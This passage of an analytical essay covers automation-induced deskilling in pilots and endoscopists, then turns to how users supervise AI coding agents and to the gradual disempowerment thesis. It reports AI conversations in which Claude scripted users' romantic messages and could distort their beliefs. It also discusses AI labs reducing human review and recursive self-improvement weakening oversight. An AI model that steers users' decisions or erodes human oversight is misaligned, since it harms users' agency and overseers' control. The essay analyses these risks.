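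The 16 pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. On a modern airliner a computer stores the route, follows the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next. Without that computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune in a radio beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how the old equipment worked. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more when judging the point at which a pilot who can't land must abandon the approach. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

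Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after disabling the warnings that normally signal a fault. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. In the hardest test, a blockage made every speed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until an alarm warned of a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the aircraft is flying too slowly or too steeply. Fourteen lowered the nose, which is the right first step, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the alarm at least four times.

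About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and this link accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots stopped following the flight closely once a computer did it for them. But the study had 16 pilots, and the result could equally mean that inattentive pilots navigate badly with any equipment.

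The study's larger gap is that nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, or compared them with pilots of less automated aircraft, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe does show a loss. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had declined significantly. Together, the two studies support Bainbridge more on knowledge than on manual control, since well-learned movements last for years with little practice, while the ability to work out what is happening and what comes next does not.

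### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots in control while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the ocean in less than five minutes, killing all 228 people aboard. The speed readings had recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall.

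This is the kind of emergency that Bainbridge described. It came without warning, after hours in which the pilots had little to do, and demanded an unfamiliar skill at once. But French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there, so automation can't have eroded those skills. The stall alarm's design also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed dropped very low and sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the danger back. Most of the simulator pilots in 2014 did lower the nose, but they were taking a test and had reason to expect trouble.

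### One pilot at the controls

Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls and a third to call on. Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps. The purpose is to let airlines carry fewer pilots, not to keep anyone out of danger. European rules require two pilots on any jet airliner, but already let one nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The new arrangement would leave the other pilot alone for two hours or more at a time.

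The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether letting one pilot fly alone while the other sleeps could be as safe as the present system. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, used a survey, interviews and experiments in Airbus simulators, and looked closely at what happens when the lone pilot has to wake the other. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. Their own experiment found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed, but it had few participants. The crews did report trouble working together again, partly because one pilot had just woken after a long time out of touch with the flight. Many also found it unrealistic to make a woken pilot wait before helping, particularly if that pilot was the captain.

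A half-hour recovery would not have helped on Air France 447. Manufacturers hope that new cockpit systems will brief the pilot who is waking up and support the one already awake. They did not give Rutten and colleagues the details, so the researchers could not estimate how well the systems would work.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that single-pilot flights are equally safe. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists risks that EASA could not resolve, including a lone pilot falling ill, becoming tired or drowsy, and having nobody to cross-check decisions. That headline overstates the decision, since EASA wants more research and new technology before it goes further, according to AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). Cockpits would need to manage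 the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

The agency was right to put the burden of proof on the manufacturers, even though failing to show that an arrangement is equally safe doesn't show that it is more dangerous. Airlines would collect the savings while passengers shared the risk. The experiment by Casner and colleagues also gives a reason for caution. Its second pilot stayed silent, much as a sleeping colleague would, so the first had to detect errors alone. About a third of the pilots didn't look at the working instruments beside them, which a second pilot who was awake could have pointed out.

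### Doctors who examined without AI again

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Researchers have measured actual skill loss most directly in colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can scan the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

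*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The software ran on some days and switched off automatically on others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived with unaided ones in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after it arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

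The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, means that they found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on, suggesting they were waiting for the box to appear.

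Something other than the software may have caused part of the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after adjustment for both age and sex. However, the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients and had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they couldn't adjust for these factors.

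The results on the days with AI are the best reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole six-point drop. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the software helps and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the software running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the drop has nothing to do with skill.

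### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least five millimetres, whether or not a laboratory confirmed it as an adenoma, so the two countries' rates are not directly comparable, and the changes within each group are more useful.

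| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate hardly changed. The margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, though not a smaller one. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first. These seven doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

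The Norwegian trial also tested a different situation, because its doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had kept their ability to find adenomas but had fallen into a habit of looking less hard, which a few weeks of unaided work might correct.

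Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the software had been on the research team. It also wrongly reports that the drop in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

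*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, points out that in the Japanese data doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. It suggests that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. That would be a serious harm, but an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, so the twofold gap could also mean that the patients examined without AI were sicker to begin with.

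The evidence for lasting skill loss among endoscopists is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Three of the Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

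That letter separates skill loss from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A doctor who ignores a growth because the software drew no box around it shows automation bias, but may still have the skill to find it. Practice without the software may restore a lost skill, but it does little for a doctor who trusts the software too much when using it. That doctor needs to know how often the software errs and in which cases.

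### When automation stops paying

A machine can be better than a person at a task and still make the task more dangerous, if people become bad enough at rescuing it. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that pilots flying by hand have 10 accidents per million flights. An automatic system fails 20 times per million flights, and each failure becomes an accident unless the pilot recovers from it:

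accidents = failures × (1 − recovery rate)

| Share of failures that pilots recover | Accidents per million automated flights | Compared with 10 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 8 fewer |
| 60% | 8 | 2 fewer |
| 50% | 10 | the same |
| 40% | 12 | 2 more |

With skilled pilots, the automation prevents four accidents in five. The benefit shrinks as their skills fade, and once they recover from fewer than half of the automation's failures, passengers would be safer if pilots flew by hand. The break-even recovery rate is 1 minus the accident rate by hand divided by the automation's failure rate, here 1 − (10 ÷ 20), or 50%. An airline that measured recovery when it introduced the system would be testing pilots who had spent their careers flying by hand, and their successors might do much worse.

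More reliable automation can still lead to more accidents if pilots lose skill. Suppose that engineers cut failures from 20 to 15 per million, but pilots, who now get even less practice, recover from 40% of them instead of 60%. Accidents rise from 8 to 9 per million. To reduce accidents, the airline would have to keep the recovery rate above about 47%. This example illustrates Bainbridge's final irony, that better automation may require more spending on training.

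These figures are not an estimate for real airlines, which have become much safer over the decades in which cockpits gained automation. Real pilots also recover from some failures far more easily than others. To judge a machine, a buyer needs to know both its failure rate and how often people will catch its failures after several years of using it.

### When lost skills don't matter

Losing a skill may do no harm if people no longer need it, as with shoeing horses. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, gives a medical example in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). When surgeons began to operate through small incisions, Chehade worried that younger surgeons would never learn to open the abdomen and so couldn't cope if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the patient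 up.

The reply is right when the machine fails less often than people do. If the hypothetical automatic system failed only five times per million flights, it would cause at most five accidents, even if pilots never recovered from a failure. That is half the number when pilots fly by hand, so skill loss could not make the automation more dangerous than manual flying. Training would still be worthwhile, because pilots who could rescue 60% of those flights would reduce the accidents from five to two.

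The reply also holds when the machine can fail safely, or when a second machine can take over. A mine doesn't need drivers with quick reflexes if its trucks stop themselves. Surgery became safer without the old skill partly because surgeons found new ways to handle the complications, and merely waiting for those to appear would have put patients at risk in the meantime.

The case for accepting the loss of a skill is much weaker when the machine fails silently. Pilots usually get a warning when an airliner's autopilot disconnects, but when software misses an adenoma, the doctor sees an ordinary picture with no box on it. Hospitals can measure the software's miss rate only by using skilled people, or some other reliable test, to look for what it missed. If doctors lose the skill of finding adenomas themselves, hospitals also lose one way to check whether the software is reliable enough that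 doctors no longer need that skill.

Failures that affect everyone at once are another exception. A doctor who has a bad day can ask a colleague for help, but if a hospital's software goes down, every doctor there loses it. Eric Poon of Duke Health, an American hospital system, told the same event that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". An outage matters less for a routine colonoscopy, which the hospital can postpone until the software is running again, than for an emergency.

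van de Sande and colleagues reach a similar position. They argue that doctors who no longer search every frame may spend the attention on something more useful, such as exposing the hidden folds of the bowel. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They compare AI with calculators and autopilots. The autopilot is a less comforting example than the calculator, because the pilots in the 2014 study still needed several of the skills that had weakened.

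### Whether scheduled practice works

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers found the idea laughable. Van de Sande's group similarly recommends scheduling periods of work with the AI turned off and keeping separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

Practice on real flights can add risk, since it replaces the machine with a person who may be worse at the task. In the invented example, the added risk is small. Suppose pilots fly one flight in 20 by hand, at the manual rate of 10 accidents per million flights, and recover from 60% of the automation's failures on the rest. The practice flights add 0.5 accidents per million flights overall but remove 0.4 that the automation would have caused, a net increase of 0.1. Practice would offset that increase if it raised the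 recovery rate by about half a percentage point. Pilots could also practise in a simulator, where a mistake hurts nobody.

But practice has to improve recovery by at least that much, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the study by Casner and colleagues, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. The researchers doubt that this maintains a pilot's skill at reading the instruments, because the flight director still works out what the controls should do. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed. One explanation is that airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults, which mostly teaches pilots to recognise those faults.

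Bainbridge had anticipated this, pointing out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for diagnosing faults. That suggests surprising pilots with unrehearsed faults and making them diagnose the problem without help. It also suggests concentrating on navigation and diagnosis, since skill at handling the controls lasts longer.

The colonoscopy studies are an accidental test of whether AI-free days preserve skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more manual practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If the fall in their detection rate was real, regular unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also split their time between rooms with and without AI, and showed no decline. Their unaided work may have prevented a decline, or they may not have been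 at risk of one.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to scheduled practice or no scheduled practice, which would settle whether it prevents skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions in a random order. Airlines could run a similar test with little disruption, because their pilots already attend regular simulator sessions. For a year, half of the pilots could spend part of each session on unfamiliar faults. Examiners who didn't know which pilots had done this could then compare how the two groups handled a new fault.

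## AI agents and the thesis of gradual disempowerment

Pilots and doctors accepted automation partly because it made flights and examinations safer. Programmers who let software edit a file, or people who ask a chatbot to draft a message to a former partner, were never in danger. They delegate to save time, effort or money, so their behaviour is evidence of how people delegate when convenience is the only reason. This evidence also bears on the larger fear of gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose control of their societies as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

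### How users supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, is an AI agent that writes software. The user describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. By default the user must approve each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. If the user switches on automatic approval, the agent acts at once, and the user can watch and interrupt it or do something else.

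According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts work until it stops.

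Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from inspecting every step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. Approving hundreds of small actions may also be less careful than it sounds, since people stop reading what they approve. Switching on automatic approval therefore does not by itself mean that someone has delegated too much.

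The interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance, though. In 32% of them, users were correcting the agent or giving it missing technical context. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the rise from 5% to 9% could therefore reflect impatience. Experienced users also let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and Anthropic did not measure how many mistakes they missed.

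The comparison between new and experienced users may also be skewed by who kept using the agent. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case part of the rise would not reflect a change in anyone's habits.

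Users also let the agent work for longer. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users were gradually trusting the agent with more. The longest turns then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

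Anthropic argues that users still delegate less than they could. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that a Claude model of the time had an even chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. But a test in which failure has no consequences is a poor guide to how much supervision real work needs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in more delegation because it sells the agent. Anthropic's records of its own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. When people intervene less and get better results, the extra delegation is probably justified.

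Anthropic also examined nearly a million single actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring by the standard of Tomašev and colleagues, who want stricter limits on irreversible tasks. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, where errors are usually harder to spot. Anthropic says this is because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude itself classified the actions, without information on whether anyone reviewed the finished work, so the true level of supervision may be higher.

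These figures cover a short period in a fast-changing market. In a later analysis of about 235,000 people up to April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the share of projects that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Letting an assistant decide personal matters

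Programmers can test a program by running it, but people also hand over decisions that nobody can test that way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of their examples, a person who wants to protect a local forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position, the action does not fit their values, even though their beliefs were accurate and their values were their own.

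An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to cause any of these three problems. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Low rates can still mean many people. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users, so if each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 of those had the same severe potential, there would be 400,000 such conversations a week.

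The researchers measured potential because they usually could not see what users did next, but some conversations contained evidence of harm. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and received exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They accepted the text with little or no change and came back for the next instruction. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

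Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. The ratings are more troubling, because users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use such approval to train models, so they could encourage the behaviour. Users may really want to defer to someone else, but they usually give a thumbs-up before they see the consequences, so a user who later felt that the message "wasn't me" may well have liked the draft.

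Sharma and colleagues measure outcomes rather than human agency or abilities. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to perceive the world accurately or act on their values. Under their definition, someone who has a satellite navigator is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. A user who gets good advice every day could therefore gradually become unable to manage without it and never appear in their figures.

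### When checking stops paying

Users have a simple financial reason to check less as agents improve. Suppose a small software company uses an agent to make changes to its programs. Checking a change costs £2 of someone's time and catches every error. An error that gets through costs the company £1,000 to repair. The company should check if:

error rate × cost of an error > cost of a check

If an error costs the company £1,000 and a check costs £2, checking saves money only when the agent makes errors in more than 0.2% of changes. At a 1% error rate, each unchecked change costs the company £10 on average, so the check is worth paying for. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the average loss is £1, and the company saves money by not checking.

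Suppose that each error also exposes customers' data and costs them £5,000. The full cost of an error is then £6,000, so at an error rate of 0.1% an unchecked change costs the company and its customers £6 on average. The £2 check is still worth making overall, but the company loses by making it, because it pays for the check and bears only £1 of the £6. The table gives the totals for 10,000 changes.

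| Error rate and policy | Errors that get through | Cost to the company | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, all checked | 0 | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| 1%, none checked | 100 | £100,000 | £500,000 | £600,000 |
| 0.1%, all checked | 0 | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| 0.1%, none checked | 10 | £10,000 | £50,000 | £60,000 |

When the agent improves and the company stops checking its work, the company saves £10,000 and its customers lose £50,000. People are worse off overall even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors, much as more reliable automation can cause more accidents if pilots lose the skill to take over when it fails. The company has compared its own costs correctly, but its interests differ from society's whenever the error rate is between 0.033% (£2 ÷ £6,000) and 0.2%.

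The example assumes that the company knows the error rate, but in practice the company has to infer the rate from past checks. If the true rate is 0.3%, checking is still worth the cost, but there is about a 22% chance that 500 checks in a row will find nothing wrong (0.997 to the power of 500). Stopping after such a run would seem sensible, but it would be a mistake, and the manager would learn of it only when something broke. Real checks also miss errors, particularly when the person checking has found nothing for weeks. A check that caught half the errors would be worth half as much.

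Making the company pay its customers' losses would solve the problem in principle, because the company would then face the full £6,000 and keep checking. But somebody would have to trace a leak to one careless change, perhaps a year later. Cheaper checks would also help. If automated tests could check a change for 50 pence, checking would be worth the money for the company even at 0.1%. But software that checks software may miss the same errors, just as a second flight with the same mine detector misses many of the same mines.

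Competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A company that keeps checking at the 0.1% rate spends £10,000 more per 10,000 changes than a rival that has stopped, and its customers may never notice the difference.

### How small replacements could add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that pressures of this kind, repeated across society, could lead people to lose control of it. The scenario doesn't require an AI that rebels or a sudden leap in what AI can do. The outcome could be bad for people in general even if every system did just what its owner wanted. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and the study of Claude conversations.

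Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence matters more. Companies and governments have always needed people's labour and judgement, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This effect is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

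A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would spending unless something else replaced the income. Businesses would then have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could run their businesses without the strikers.

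Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to delegate work to AI whether or not their managers like it. An AI system can work all day, and copying it takes only computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers pay taxes on wages and must follow safety and minimum-wage laws, which have few equivalents for AI. People may also stop training for work they expect machines to take, so skills could be lost before the machines arrive. With fewer people able to do the work, the machines would be harder to refuse.

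The state also depends on people, because it taxes their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have little incentive to give citizens a say. It could also use AI to influence citizens' beliefs, making it harder for them to organise. In culture, AI could become the cheaper or more appealing source of art, conversation and companionship, so fewer of the ideas and stories people encounter would come from other people.

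Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the winning teams are those whose human members defer most to the machine, important work could drift away from what people value while people still appear to be doing it.

The three systems could weaken one another. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies enriched by AI could spend some of their gains on lobbying and shaping public opinion, then profit from the resulting policies. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people cannot meet basic needs. They believe gradual disempowerment could end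 in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

The last step, to extinction, is much less certain than the earlier ones. A fall in workers' share of income would be an ordinary economic change that economists could measure. Extinction would require people to keep losing influence long after the losses had become obvious and painful.

### Past automation, legal power and the chance to change course

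The obvious reason to doubt the thesis is that looms, tractors and computers all replaced workers, yet living standards rose. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines either made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move to work that machines could not do. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do, and AI may learn to do both.

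The main factual disagreement is whether machines will be able to do nearly every part of most jobs. If even a small part still needs a person, that part may become more valuable as machines make the rest cheap, and wages could rise as they did before. If machines can do nearly everything, those earlier gains are a poor guide. Workers' steady 60% share of income supports both sides. It shows that two centuries of inventions did not push workers out of the economy, and it gives people a number to watch for signs that AI is doing so.

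The thesis could also hold if living standards rose. Suppose AI triples the size of an economy while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers' total income rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9 times the size of the original economy, but their share has halved, and they have lost much of their power over what the economy produces. People disagree about how bad this relative disempowerment would be. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and health might accept it, while someone who cares about self-government would not.

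Another reply is that people would keep their legal power, because machines don't own companies or vote. Shareholders, including pension funds, own the machines, and citizens can elect governments that tax the profits and share them out. Retired people offer partial evidence for this, since few employers need their labour, yet many countries pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes. Being needed for their labour also probably protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Slave owners depended on the work of enslaved people but treated them atrociously, and slavery ended largely through law, revolt and war.

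Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or government payments could keep people prosperous, but they expect people to have less and less say in decisions. An owner who can't follow what an AI manager does can legally dismiss it but has little basis for deciding when to. The example of pensioners is also limited, since workers pay for pensions and expect to draw them themselves. No country's people have had to persuade their government to support a whole population whose work nobody needed.

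Oil-rich states are the closest comparison, because their governments can live on oil revenue with little need to tax citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that oil did not generally cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. This suggests that countries with strong elections and courts before the money arrives have a good chance of keeping them, which is encouraging for existing democracies but less so for other countries.

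Critics can also say that people replace systems that serve them badly. Customers leave a bank whose software mistreats them, and voters remove governments. San Francisco's supervisors withdrew permission for lethal police robots within a week of granting it. This works if people notice the problem, have an alternative and can bear the losses from switching. San Francisco lost almost nothing by giving up lethal robots. But Kulveit and colleagues expect a situation in which every bank has had to adopt similar software to survive, leaving customers with no better bank to switch to.

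"Gradual Disempowerment" considers the objection that people would notice the change and act together. It replies that a booming economy would hide the change and that companies would have the money to resist correction. This shows that people might fail to act, but not that they probably would. People have often regulated profitable industries after they caused much harm, and the harm from gradual disempowerment would fall on voters, who are best placed to object while elections still work.

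### What AI experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

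Two of the risks are close to over-delegation: loss of human agency and autonomy, and overreliance on AI and its unsafe use. Loss of human agency was not among the five risks that experts rated most severe, or the five they most often picked as a top concern. But they gave it, like all 24 risks, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if governments and companies take pragmatic steps against it. Only five risks stayed above 10% under that assumption, and loss of human agency was not one of them. Overreliance ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity, so experts apparently worry about it but don't expect it to be among the worst disasters.

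Power centralisation, in which power and wealth concentrate among those who control AI, scored much higher. Experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, and 23.5% of them named it as one of their top three concerns. On these ratings, experts worry more about a few people gaining control through AI than about people in general losing control to machines. Kulveit and colleagues treat these as separate dangers, though one could lead to the other.

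The survey defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. American officials value preventing one death at $13 million, so a million deaths would equal a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. A 5% chance of a "catastrophe" is therefore very different from a 5% chance that people lose control of their societies. The experts chose their own fields and may be more alarmed about them than others would be, and Saeri and colleagues note that the experts were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

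The survey may also understate this particular risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, and five years is a short time for a process defined by being gradual. The survey's ranking is reasonable evidence that few experts expect human agency to collapse by 2030, but weak evidence about 2050.

### How much the AI companies still need people

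If competition forces organisations to hand over control to AI, the companies that build it should be among the first, because they have the best systems, expert users and strong competitors. They have also begun to publish measurements, because many people worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's working code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human input. People also checked every change before release, and they still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

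The 88% figure is the share of changes that staff did not delegate completely. The share they did delegate completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It would reach half in about 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the start of 2028 if it kept growing at the same proportional rate. Two data points are not enough to show which projection is closer, but either date leaves an institution little time to redesign how it supervises its work.

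Delegating a change completely is different from giving up control of it, since a person still approves the release. But a reviewer who sees four good changes for every one they used to write has less time for each, and the sums about the £2 check apply to the reviewer too. The share of changes reviewed by people would stay at 100% even if each review shrank to a glance. A more useful measure would be how often reviewers catch errors planted as a test.

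DeepMind's statements about whether AI is speeding up its research have also shifted. In October the company reported no significant acceleration overall. Its internal index of progress had risen faster since April, by 0.118 points a month against 0.091 before, but the difference could have been due to chance. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the effect grew in the autumn or is still too small for the index to detect. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep people overseeing the process because of concerns about losing control, but he also called being at the frontier "priority zero". The thesis of gradual disempowerment predicts that the aim of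 staying at the frontier will gradually weaken the commitment to human oversight.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that, between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

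Its researchers have nevertheless come to depend on the agents. In a survey, they said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Nobody made the trade, and people who answer such surveys often overstate what they would give up. But the answers suggest that taking the work back would already set these teams back a long way, even though the tools hardly existed two years earlier and the teams still employ people who remember how to work without them. By contrast, a bomb squad whose robot breaks down can still send a technician forward in a suit.

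### Whether the bomb robot leads here

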